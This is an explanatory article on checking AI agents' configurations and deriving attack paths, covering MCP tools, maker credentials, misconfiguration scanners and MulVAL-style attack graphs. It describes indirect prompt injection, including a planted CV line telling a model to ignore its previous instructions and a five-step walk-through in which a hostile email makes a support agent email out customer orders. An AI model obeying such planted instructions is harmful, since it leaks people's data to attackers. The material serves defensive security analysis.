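# Security posture management for AI agents: checking configurations and finding attack paths

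## What is an AI agent's security posture?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. It can look up a record, run a program or send a message, then read the result and decide what to do next, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer. Companies use agents to answer support tickets, process invoices and write code. For each agent, somebody has to decide which tools it gets, whose permissions it uses, who may talk to it and which data it can read. Those decisions make up the agent's configuration. The agent's security posture is, roughly, how well that configuration lets it withstand an attack.

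In its glossary entry *security posture*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the general term more broadly, as the security status of an organisation's networks, information and systems, given the people, equipment and policies it has for defending them. Another NIST entry, *configuration settings*, covers the parameters that affect a system's security posture, its functionality or both. An agent's settings very often affect both. The settings that make an agent dangerous are mostly the ones that make it useful, so switching everything off isn't a workable way to secure it. Posture management means inspecting the settings continuously to find and correct weaknesses before anyone attacks them.

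### The parts of a configuration

Most agents run the same loop. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, describes it as planning, selecting a tool, executing the call and updating the agent's state, again and again until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. The configuration fixes what each turn of the loop can touch. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, lists the components: a model, tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows, plus the triggers that start the agent and the privileges it acts with. An administrator meets them as settings something like these:

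| Part | What it fixes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Which language model makes the decisions | A commercial model that the provider hosts |
| Instructions | The standing text that tells the model its job | "Answer questions about deliveries and returns" |
| Tools | What the agent can do | A function that issues refunds |
| Data sources | What the agent can read | A folder of product manuals |
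| Memory | What the agent keeps between sessions | Notes on a customer's earlier complaints |
| Execution identity | Whose permissions apply | A service account that can read one database |
| Users | Who may invoke the agent | Members of the support team |
| Triggers | What starts the agent when no one asks it to | A new message in a mailbox |
| Approval rules | Which actions need a person's consent | Any refund above $100 |
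| Links to other agents | Which agents it can instruct or hear from | A billing agent that accepts its requests |

Agents get many of their tools through MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside systems, and an MCP server is a program that uses it to offer tools or data to agents. One server might provide access to a company's calendar, and another to its customer database. The server also supplies a description of each tool. Under the specification, developers should treat these descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Applications must also get the user's explicit consent before calling a tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this, so compliance depends on each application. MCP is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly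 downloads of its development kits, a fourfold rise within the year.

A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and files that an agent can load for a task. In the Agent Skills format, it is a folder built around a file named SKILL.md. At startup, the agent reads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and may then run any code in the folder. The AI developer Anthropic created the format and released it as an open standard in December 2025 (*Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*). Skills are awkward to inspect because they bring in both text the model will tend to follow and programs it may run, and the short description may not reveal either.

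The execution identity is the account whose permissions apply when the agent acts. Some agents use the user's login, and some have their own account. Others run on maker credentials, where the agent stores its builder's login and uses it for everyone. Microsoft (2026) lists maker credentials among ten misconfigurations its researchers find in agents made with Copilot Studio, its low-code agent builder. A builder chooses their own login for convenience during testing and then publishes the agent, after which every user acts with the builder's permissions. Copilot Studio normally defaults to the user's credentials and warns builders who change this, but Microsoft also says that maker credentials are the default for certain tools.

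### Prompt injection

All this is much more worrying because agents can't reliably follow only their owners' instructions. In a prompt injection, an agent reads text as data but follows it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well do so. This is *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read.

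SQL injection, the older attack in the title, slips a database command into an input such as a web form. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database so that it can never be interpreted as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) without ever separating instructions from data. Developers can mark off the outside text, train models to prioritise the developer's instructions, or scan for suspicious content, though a filter for known phrases is weak because an attacker can always find another wording. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but David C thinks it very possible that nothing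 will ever eliminate the risk.

David C advises assuming that an injected instruction could do the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools the model can call. The same article passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. So an agent that reads strangers' email should not have a tool that its owner wouldn't give a stranger. Configuration matters mainly because whether the model follows a given injected instruction is a matter of chance that the operator has limited control over, but the operator does choose what the model can reach if it follows one.

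### A support agent with sensible settings

In a hypothetical example, an online shop gets a few hundred customer emails a day, most asking where a parcel is. Someone on the support team builds an agent to answer them.

The agent starts whenever anyone sends a message to the support address, because customers write from addresses the shop has never seen. It queries the order database through an MCP server to find out where parcels are. The queries run under the builder's own login, because customers have no database accounts the agent could use, and getting a dedicated account would have meant waiting weeks for the IT department. That login can read every order, because support staff have to deal with every customer. The agent can send email to any address, because customers use every mail provider. Nobody approves the replies, because checking each one would take most of the time the agent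 saves.

Any of these choices would survive a meeting. Now somebody outside the shop writes in.

1. The attacker sends a message that asks about a late parcel and, further down, tells the agent to look up last month's orders and email the names and addresses to the attacker.
2. The agent starts by itself and reads the message, so the attacker's text now sits alongside the builder's instructions.
3. The model follows the planted instruction. It may not do so the first time, but the attacker can try another wording tomorrow.
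4. The MCP server runs the query under the builder's login. The database checks whether the builder may read those orders, and the builder may.
5. The agent puts the results in an email and sends it.

The attacker was an outsider who only had permission to write to the support address. The attack worked without a stolen password or an exploited bug because the builder's login and the email tool provided the other access it needed.

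The attack depends on the combination of settings. If the agent could read only the sender's orders, the same message would get the attacker only a list of their own parcels, or one other customer's if they forged the sender address. If the agent could only save drafts, the data would stay inside the shop until a person sent the email. But restricting the agent to replying to the sender would not stop the attack, because the attacker is the sender. Microsoft recommends limiting an agent's email to approved domains or fixed recipients, which works for an internal agent but not for one that has to write to the public.

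People do seem to build agents this way. Microsoft gives the example of a help-desk agent that reaches a customer database through an MCP tool and requires no authentication, because its builder expected only colleagues to use it. By Microsoft's count, this setup has more than half of the ten misconfigurations. Microsoft says such agents are surprisingly common, but it gives no figures, and it sells a product that finds them.

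### Misconfigurations, vulnerabilities, exposures, paths and incidents

A *misconfiguration* is a setting that gives more access or less protection than the deployment needs. NIST defines it similarly, as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. The clearest case in the shop is the login, which lets the agent read everyone's orders when it needs only those of the person writing to it. The email tool is harder to call a misconfiguration, since the agent can't do its job without it.

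A *software vulnerability* is a flaw in a program, such as an MCP server that runs commands hidden in an order number. The program's maintainer has to fix it, whereas the shop can correct its own settings right away. NIST's entry for *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen definitions, from a mistake in computer software to "the inability to withstand adversity", and many would also cover a bad setting. For one of its validation programmes, NIST reserves the word for software flaws. This narrow sense is more useful for agents, because the shop's agent may contain no flawed software. Prompt injection fits neither term well, because it is a weakness of the model that vendors can't simply patch and customers can't switch off.

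An *exposure* is a condition an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has used it. The editors of CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, distinguished exposures from vulnerabilities in 1999. Their criteria for an exposure include a capability that behaves as expected but is easy to compromise, and a point where attackers are likely to try to get in. One of their examples was *finger*, an old network service that gave out information about a machine's users, as it was designed to do. The shop's open mailbox and its email tool also work as designed, and they are exposures of the same kind. The editors observed that an exposure violates only *some* reasonable security policies. Similarly, whether a mailbox that accepts strangers' messages is a fault depends on what the agent is for.

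An *attack path* is a sequence of steps from an attacker's starting point to something of value, in which each step makes the next possible. The five steps above form one. Microsoft (2026) shows another, in which an attacker goes through an API open to the internet to reach an agent that draws on a store of sensitive data. Some posture tools search for such paths in an attack graph, a network of components or conditions whose links show which steps make others possible.

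NIST defines a *Computer Security Incident* as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security policy. The shop's agent could run for years with its attack path open and never have an incident if nobody sends the email. A tool that reports forty attack paths has therefore not found any incidents.

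### Where posture management came from

Posture management began in cloud computing, where customers set many of the access rules themselves and sometimes get them wrong. CIO Africa links the rise of posture management tools to a run of breaches. In 2018 GoDaddy and a partner of Walmart left storage on Amazon's cloud open to the internet, and in 2019 a former Amazon employee took data from Capital One through a misconfigured firewall. The research firm Gartner coined the name "cloud security posture management", in a 2019 paper according to Packt's *What is CSPM?*. TechTarget's *cloud security posture management (CSPM)* describes tools that compare a cloud environment with a set of best practices and known risks. *Cloud Security Posture Management* (Nguyen, October 2019) called these tools relatively new. Vendors have since extended the same products to cover AI. Microsoft's *AI security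 posture management* is part of the company's cloud posture plan. It inventories AI components, makes recommendations and searches for attack paths.

Posture management differs from runtime monitoring, which watches an agent while it works. In Microsoft's product documentation, posture management runs queries that look for misconfigurations, risky settings and excessive permissions, while runtime protection inspects prompts, tool calls and tool responses and can block an action before it happens. Attack testing, or red teaming, means attacking the agent to see what it does.

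Patel (2026) uses the term more broadly in *AI Agent Posture Management*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The article includes continuous monitoring and kill switches, on the grounds that permissions alone give an incomplete picture and the risk lies in what data an agent actually reads and moves. Patel has a point, since the shop's settings show that the agent can read every order, but only its logs would show whether it ever reads more than one at a time. The narrow sense is still better, because including every defence in posture management would leave no way to ask whether inspecting the settings does any good by itself.

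In the shop, a posture tool could report, before any hostile email arrives, that the agent reads outside mail, has a login that gives access to every order and can write to any address. It could not predict whether the model would obey a particular message. A red team could test this, but only with the messages it thought of. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents can act differently on identical prompts and may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A runtime monitor would detect the real attack only as an unusually large query under the builder's name, followed by a long email to a stranger, and would have to distinguish that email from a few hundred ordinary replies before it was sent.

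## What can a tool learn by checking settings one at a time?

A checklist scanner has to find the company's agents and work out what each one can do before it can test their settings against its rules. Finding the agents is harder than writing the rules, which are mostly simple, and the scanner produces no warnings about agents it misses.

### Finding the agents

Agents are easiest to find on a platform that keeps a register of them. Copilot Studio records every agent a company's staff build on it, so a scanner with administrative access can read the whole list, including each agent's settings. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, granting that access takes two switches, one turned on by a Defender administrator and the other by an administrator of Power Platform, the system underneath Copilot Studio. Discovery can also depend on the customer's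 licence. In July 2026 Microsoft moved discovery of individual agents on Foundry, its platform for developers, to a separate licence called Agent 365. Customers with only the older cloud posture plan still see their Foundry accounts and projects, but not the agents inside them.

This route misses agents built anywhere else, and the platform's records can be incomplete. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that for at least four weeks in 2025 Copilot Studio didn't log some changes to agents' sharing, authentication and publication. Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, but in March 2026 two of the four kinds of event were again sometimes missing from the log. A scanner that rereads the current settings every day would still catch the result of an unlogged change, which a scanner relying on the log would miss.

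Code repositories hold the agents that developers write themselves, along with the files that declare their MCP servers and permissions. Scanning these repositories can catch a bad setting before anyone deploys it. But low-code agents usually have no repository, many scripts exist only on a developer's laptop, and a file in a repository doesn't show whether anyone runs the agent it describes.

Coding agents also run on employees' machines, with the user's permissions. Microsoft (2026) reports that by June 2026 Defender could discover more than 25 types of local agents and MCP servers on managed Windows and macOS devices. It works from a list of supported products, such as Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Desktop. For each agent, Defender records details including the configured MCP servers it detects and whether the agent's actions are approved automatically. The inventory has one entry for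 each combination of user, device and agent type. In Microsoft's example, Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one laptop appears as a single agent, although the folders could easily have different settings.

A home-made script isn't on any list of products. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) considered whether a scanner could recognise such agents by their behaviour, and concluded that behaviour alone isn't enough. An agent holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so do package installers and code editors with built-in terminals. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Their open-source program, Agent Detector, therefore compares what is running on a Windows machine with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for model services. It combines the result with configuration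 files, installed software and Windows' own history of what has run.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector five times on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Two simple behaviour-based rules flagged every harmless lookalike, while Agent Detector flagged none and found every agent in most of the runs. Its main weakness is timing. Some model providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector can identify a connection to them only while Windows still has the name it looked up in its cache, which is between one and five minutes. The program runs once an hour, and a single scan caught an intermittent agent only about one time in three.

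It also misses agents that start and finish between scans, agents inside WSL 2 (a Linux system that runs within Windows), and MCP servers declared in a project folder instead of the user's profile. A repository scan might find the project files if someone commits them. Agents that run in a provider's cloud leave nothing on the laptop to find. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that twenty-four programs on one machine are far too few to give a detection rate for real companies. Still, most of these gaps result from how the detection works, so they would probably occur elsewhere too.

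### Working out what an agent can do

After finding an agent, the scanner lists its parts. Software companies already keep a *software bill of materials*, an inventory of the packages inside a program, so they can tell which products are affected when a package has a flaw. An *agent bill of materials* extends this to the agent's model, prompts, tools and memory, and in fuller versions to the links between them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) presents it as a concept, with no working tool or ratified standard. One obstacle is that a company using a commercial model can't fingerprint model weights it never sees. The survey proposes that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a version.

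Listing more of an agent's components does little by itself to help a security team. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) notes that an inventory of dependencies may show that an agent imports a browser library, but not whether it can send an external email without approval. *AgentFlow* (2026) would also record which agents can invoke which tools and which safeguards protect the most consequential actions.

The scanner has to establish what each tool does before it can fill in an entry such as "can send email". The easiest evidence to get is the description that the MCP server supplies for the model to read. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It counts a tool as inconsistent if its described function differs from the function in its code, or if the description omits effects of running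 it. A language model made the comparisons. Because the wording of a question tends to bias a model's answer, Shi and colleagues asked it once whether the description and code matched and once whether they conflicted, then used a third prompt to settle any disagreement.

By this method, 9.93% of the tools had descriptions that didn't match their code. One example in the paper is a weather tool that also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The most common fault was the less worrying one of describing functions that the code couldn't perform. The share of tools with undisclosed actions is therefore smaller than a tenth, but a scanner that only reads descriptions would still miss a lot of tools.

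A tool's code is better evidence when the scanner can read it. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a scanner that searches code for patterns. A Python call that starts another program suggests that the tool can execute commands, and a file opened for writing suggests that it can change files. The scanner can flag harmless code that matches a pattern and miss disguised code that doesn't. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers, it flagged both of those written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it can't yet analyse.

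The same scanner can also run a server in a sandbox, send it hostile inputs and record which files, network connections and programs it touches. This test flagged all nine servers, but five of the seven JavaScript servers got the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their planted flaws ranged from a lookalike name to outdated packages. The sandbox was probably responding to something those servers had in common. The set included no harmless servers, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. Sandbox testing also shows only what a tool does with the inputs tried.

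Even a complete account of what a tool does doesn't show what it should be able to do. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), which tests which files MCP tools actually reach, notes that a tool's description can include staging local files without specifying which directories are allowed. The method therefore has to infer a policy for each tool before it can classify any access as excessive. Most checklist scanners avoid this problem because someone has written the policy in advance, as a rule that applies to every agent.

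### Two rules written out

A rule is a set of conditions on the inventory. Defender stores repeated snapshots of each agent's settings in a table, and a rule is a query that takes the latest snapshot of each agent and filters the results. Microsoft publishes a family of these queries whose names begin *Copilot Studio AI Agents*. One of them looks for agents that an attacker could use to email data out of the company. Leaving aside a filter on where the record came from, it flags an agent when all of these conditions hold:

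- Nobody has deleted the agent.
- Generative orchestration is on, which means that the model chooses the tools and supplies their inputs as it goes along.
- One of the agent's tools is Outlook's action for sending an email.
- The builder has fixed none of that action's inputs, so the model decides on the recipient, the subject and the text.

The last condition is narrower than it may look. If a builder fixes the subject line and leaves the recipient to the model, the inputs are no longer empty and the agent passes. An agent that sends its mail through an MCP server also passes, because the query looks only for the Outlook action. (Another Microsoft query covers email to external mailboxes.)

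A *Copilot Studio AI Agents* query for maker credentials is simpler. Apart from the same filter, it flags an agent when both of these hold:

- The agent is published.
- At least one action, either among the agent's tools or inside one of its conversation topics, connects in "Maker" mode.

If the online shop had built its support agent in Copilot Studio, a check like this should have found the builder's login on the order database. It would have given the same warning if the builder were a trainee whose login opened nothing of interest, because the rule doesn't test what the login can reach. This is a limitation, but it also makes such rules easy to run and use. They need only the agent's own settings, anyone can see why a warning appeared, and each warning points to something a person can change.

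### Microsoft's lists

Both rules come with the list of ten Copilot Studio misconfigurations that Microsoft published in February 2026. Seventeen queries go with it.

| Misconfiguration | What the queries look for |
| --- | --- |
| Broad sharing | Agents shared with the whole organisation or beyond it |
| No authentication | Agents that people can use without logging in |
| Risky web requests | Unencrypted requests, unusual ports, or direct calls to services that have a managed connector |
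| Email that could carry data out | Inputs left to the model, or external recipients |
| Dormant components | Agents idle for 30 days, unused actions, old connections that use the maker's login |
| Maker credentials | Published agents or MCP tools that run on the builder's login |
| Hard-coded credentials | Passwords or keys written into topics or actions |
| MCP tools | Any agent with an MCP tool configured |
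| Missing instructions | Published agents with generative orchestration and no instructions |
| No active owner | Agents whose owner's account is disabled |

Some of these, such as a password in plain text, are faults almost anywhere. Others may be fine, depending on the agent. Judging by its name, the MCP query would flag every agent that has an MCP tool, whatever the tool does, and an agent meant for the public may properly require no login. Microsoft's advice starts with asking the owner whether the setting is intentional. The number of warnings a company gets from this list is therefore a poor measure of how many misconfigurations it has.

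Microsoft also has a separate list of recommendations for AI systems in Defender for Cloud, which covers Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft's reference includes only eight recommendations that concern agents. The rest are ordinary cloud checks on networks, keys, encryption and logs, applied to the services around the agents. The eight include a medium-severity warning when nobody has listed which of an MCP server's tools the agent may call, and another when an agent has no instructions.

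Two of the eight depend on more than one setting. Defender first judges from an agent's tools and configuration whether it is susceptible to indirect prompt injection. If it is, and it can take MCP actions without a person's approval, Defender issues a high-severity recommendation to add approval. It issues another if the susceptible agent's guardrails (filters on what goes into and comes out of the model) are too weak. Microsoft described this approach in January 2026 as a way to set priorities, since an agent with both high autonomy and high injection risk is more likely to suffer a successful attack. These are still checklist rules, because each assessment is based on a single agent's own settings, but they are much more informative than a rule that flags every MCP tool.

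### The OWASP lists

Many rules outside Microsoft derive from lists by OWASP, an open community of security practitioners. Three of them are relevant to agents.

| No. | Language-model applications (2026) | Agentic applications (December 2025) | MCP (beta) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack | Mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse | Privileges that expand over time |
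| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse | Tool poisoning |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain | Supply chain and dependency tampering |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution | Command injection and execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning | Prompt injection |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents | Weak authentication and authorisation |
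| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures | Lack of audit records |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Exploitation of people's trust in agents | Shadow MCP servers |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents | Context injection and over-sharing |

"Excessive agency" roughly means that an agent has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, so it is the entry closest to posture management. According to SC Media, it ranks third in the 2026 list for language-model applications. OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for that edition. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) relies more on expert opinion, although it includes an example incident for six of its ten entries. OWASP's MCP list is still in a trial phase.

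All three are lists of risks, so someone has to turn each risk into a condition on a setting. This is easy for weak authentication and for exposed secrets, where the scanner searches files for keys. But "cascading failures" and "rogue agents" don't correspond to any particular setting. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its rules cover all ten categories even if some have only one or two narrow checks.

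### How accurate is a rule-based scanner?

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner with 57 rules that cover all ten agentic categories, including ten rules for supply chain and nine each for tool misuse and identity. The scanner reads Python code and configuration files without running the agent. In the code, it traces whether text from a user or a model can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. In MCP configuration files, it looks for problems such as overly broad file system access, servers from unverified sources, exposed secrets, and missing sandboxes or authentication.

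Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score. A suspicious operation starts at 0.90 if it is in a function that the agent can call as a tool, and at 0.55 if it is in an ordinary function. If the code cleans the input first, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.20, so 0.90 becomes 0.18. It suppresses findings below 0.30 as likely false alarms. A score of 0.60 or more produces a warning, and 0.92 or more marks a fault that needs immediate action. Zhang and colleagues chose these thresholds by experiment, without a formal model.

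In a test on 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. That gives a recall of 95% (the share of real faults found) and a precision of 87% (the share of findings that were real). Two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11, although Bandit's results account for only 37 of the 42 vulnerabilities. Neither raised a false alarm. The comparison doesn't prove much, because neither scanner has rules for MCP configuration.

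Zhang and colleagues assembled the benchmark themselves, and the tool did worse on MCP configurations than its average suggests. All six false alarms came from the MCP configuration rules, which flagged safe patterns. The benchmark has only nine or ten MCP faults (the paper gives both figures), so roughly two in five findings were wrong in the part of the test closest to posture management. The proportion could well be higher in ordinary use, because the benchmark has almost two faults per sample and most companies' files presumably have fewer, which leaves more safe settings to flag by mistake for each real fault.

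### What 3,171 repositories contained

The best evidence on how common these settings are comes from *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Red Hat. It covers 3,171 public GitHub repositories containing configuration for AI coding agents, selected from 9,295 candidates by removing duplicates, failed scans and repositories with too little configuration. Of these, 2,660 were *setups*, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills, MCP servers, permission settings and subagents (helpers to which the main agent delegates work). The other 511 were collections of skills.

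Kapner and colleagues report three kinds of security exposure.

The most common finding was an unpinned MCP package, in 260 setups (9.8%). The configuration names a package to fetch and run but doesn't give a version, so the program that the agent runs can change while the configuration stays the same. If an attacker takes over the package, the next update may install the attacker's code. Among the 1,063 setups that use MCP, 24.5% had an unpinned package.

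The other two concern commands that an agent may run without asking. In 67 setups (2.5%), the settings approved a broad class of commands in advance, for example any Python program. In 101 setups (3.8%), a skill gave a similar approval. In the coding agent Claude Code, a skill's approval lasts only until the user's next message, which limits the damage somewhat. The three kinds of exposure affect 409 setups (15.4%) in total, with repositories that had more than one kind counted once. Kapner and colleagues also counted formatting faults, such as subagents without a description, which raise the total to 475 (17.9%). These faults matter less for security, because Claude Code skips such a subagent.

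To check the scanner, Kapner and colleagues wrote a second program that downloaded the flagged repositories again and applied the same rules independently. The two programs agreed on 8,435 of 8,549 findings. A language model then classified the doubtful cases, and one of the researchers reviewed the results by hand. The researcher agreed with the recorded labels 93.3% of the time overall, but only 70.7% on the cases the model had classified. After correcting for chance, agreement on those cases was weak (a kappa of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce).

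None of this caught a mistake about the command *find*. On Unix-like systems, find searches for files, but with the option "-exec" it runs another command on the files it finds. The scanner therefore treated a setting that approved every use of find as permission to run anything. This is wrong for Claude Code, whose documentation states that such an approval doesn't extend to "-exec" or to the option that deletes files, though it's a sensible reading of the command itself. Once Kapner and colleagues read the documentation, they removed 62 findings, 36 from settings and 26 from skills. The second program had agreed with the scanner on all 62 because the same team had built both on the same misunderstanding, so the agreement showed only that each program had applied the rule as written.

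The correction removed 15 setups from the count, which changed the overall rate only a little. The larger concern is that other rules may be wrong too, since the team hasn't tested the remaining permission patterns exhaustively. Rules can also go out of date. As of version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, a project's own settings can no longer turn off permission checks, so a scanner with an old rule would still flag a setting that has no effect.

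The choice of rules had a much larger effect on the headline figure. With all 31 candidate rules, the scanner flagged 678 setups, or 25.5%. Limiting the count to the six categories in the final report cut this to 503, and all later steps, including the find correction and the case-by-case review, removed only 28 more. Any figure for the share of misconfigured agents therefore needs to specify which rules it uses. Kapner and colleagues also looked only for repositories that advertise their agent configuration, and private company setups may be better or worse.

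Above all, the 15.4% is a rate of declarations. Kapner and colleagues separate three things a finding might establish: that a line exists in a file, that the agent software gives the line a certain meaning, and that someone's running agent uses it. The scan establishes the first and the documentation helps with the second, but the study didn't measure the third. A user may never load the file, a sandbox may contain the command, or a stricter rule elsewhere may override the approval. Nobody ran an attack or looked for incidents in the 409 setups either. The scanner may also have missed risky settings, but the study didn't measure how often, because nobody systematically reviewed the settings it had passed.

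## How is an attack graph computed from an agent's settings?

A checklist rule tests one setting, or at most a few settings of the same agent. To find an attack path, a tool must also work out how an attacker gets from one step to the next. A tool that builds a *logical attack graph* does this with rules. It starts with a list of facts about the system, such as "this agent reads the support mailbox", and each rule specifies what an attacker gains when certain facts are all true.

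### Deriving the attack on the shop

Five facts describe the online shop's support agent well enough for this purpose:

1. Anyone can write to the support mailbox.
2. The agent reads the support mailbox.
3. The agent can query the order database with the builder's login.
4. The builder's login can read every order.
5. The agent can send email to any address.

Three rules are enough to find the attack:

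- Rule A: if an attacker can write to something that an agent reads, the attacker can instruct the agent.
- Rule B: if an attacker can instruct an agent, and the agent can query a database with a login that can read certain records, the attacker can make the agent read those records.
- Rule C: if an attacker can make an agent read certain records, and the agent can send email to any address, the attacker can obtain the records.

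The program looks for rules whose conditions all hold. At first only Rule A qualifies, because of facts 1 and 2, so the program adds the new fact that the attacker can instruct the agent. Rule B now applies, and its conclusion makes Rule C apply. On the next pass the program finds nothing new and stops. It always stops eventually, because it can form only a finite number of statements from a fixed set of names and relations, and it adds each one only once. The attack path is the record of which facts and rules led to the final conclusion.

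Rule A assumes the worst, that any text an agent reads can take control of it, as David C advises. In Datalog, a simple logic language that many of these tools use, it could look like this:

```
canInstruct(Attacker, Agent) :-
    canWrite(Attacker, Source),
    reads(Agent, Source).
```

The conclusion comes first, the symbol ":-" means "if", and the comma between conditions means "and". Capitalised words are variables. The program tries every name that fits, so this one rule covers all the company's agents and everything they read.

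A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, but several rules can lead to the same conclusion. If the agent could also save files to a public folder, a fourth rule would add another way for the attacker to get the orders, and removing the email tool would no longer be enough to stop the attack.

The graph also misses attacks that its rules don't cover. Suppose the shop restricts the agent to replying to the sender. This attack would still work, but Fact 5 would no longer be true, so Rule C wouldn't apply. The path would disappear from the graph because nobody has written a rule about replies. A report of no path means only that the tool's facts and rules don't produce one.

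### MulVAL

The best-known system of this kind is MulVAL (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005), which analyses company networks. A scanner on each machine identifies vulnerable software, a public database describes what each vulnerability lets an attacker do, and the firewall settings show which machines can reach which. Administrators add the user accounts, the location of important data and a policy on who may access it. MulVAL then derives all the access an attacker could gain and reports any that the policy doesn't allow.

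The original version of MulVAL had 24 rules. They cover general methods of attack, such as exploiting a program that accepts network connections, rather than particular vulnerabilities. A newly reported vulnerability therefore requires new facts but usually no new rules.

Some of the rules involve no vulnerability. In one simulated attack, the attacker exploits a flaw in a web server, then uses that server's permitted connection to a file server to exploit the file server. Employees' workstations run programs stored there, so the attacker alters one of these programs and waits for someone to open it. This last step relies on ordinary file sharing, much as the attack on the shop relies on ordinary email.

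Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on part of a real network with seven hundred users. The scanner found four vulnerabilities on the workstations, but only one, in an image library, let an outsider in. The other three were in the operating system's kernel, and an attacker could exploit them only after gaining access to the machine. The administrators patched the image library and could leave the kernel alone, so they didn't have to reboot machines that had been running for months.

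Earlier attack-graph tools scaled poorly because each node represented the state of the entire network at one stage of an attack. A network described by fifty yes-or-no conditions can have more than a quadrillion such states. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, tried one of these tools on a network of ten machines with five vulnerabilities each. It took about 15 minutes to produce a graph with 10 million links. In their logical attack graphs, each node is a single fact or a single use of a rule, and the graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines. They produced graphs for networks of 1,000 machines on a desktop computer.

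This saving relies on *monotonicity*, the assumption that attackers never lose anything they have gained. The program can then keep every conclusion permanently and ignore the order of an attacker's unrelated actions. Ou, Boyer and McQueen credit the idea to *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002). The assumption is reasonable for networks, since attackers rarely lose access to one machine by breaking into another. It is less reliable for agents, because an agent may start each task with an empty context, and an attacker who controls it during one task may not control it during the next. If a rule combines what the attacker gained in both tasks, it could produce a path that no real attack could follow.

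A compact graph can also contain a huge number of paths. Ten steps in a row with two options at each need only twenty links but allow 1,024 paths. MulVAL's original path generator had this problem on a real network of just 20 machines.

Researchers still use MulVAL, and *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) applies it to software supply chains. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) saw little reason to doubt MulVAL's inferences, but found that incomplete scans and misread vulnerability data made it miss real attacks.

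### Turning agents into facts

ATAG extends MulVAL to applications in which several agents work together. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tried it on two applications, including a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. The *city selection* agent works out the destination, dates and interests from the user's request. The *travel research* agent searches the web for hotels, restaurants and sights. The *itinerary generation* agent turns the results into a plan.

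| What the fact records | Name in ATAG | In the trip planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent that takes the user's request | inputAgent | City selection |
| The agent that produces the final output | outputAgent | Itinerary generation |
| A tool that an agent has | execCode | None listed |
| A direct connection between agents | hacl | City selection to travel research, and travel research to itinerary generation |
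| An indirect exchange, such as through shared storage | dataFlow | None listed |
| Contact with the outside world | externalInteraction | Travel research and the internet |
| The model an agent runs on | llmEngine | GPT-4o-mini for all three |
| A known weakness of a model | vulExists | Three weaknesses of GPT-4o-mini |
| A missing guardrail | missingGuardrail | City selection doesn't filter its input |

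Gandhi and colleagues take most of these facts from a description of the application rather than its live settings, and they call the process semi-automated. A posture tool would have to fill in the same table from its inventory.

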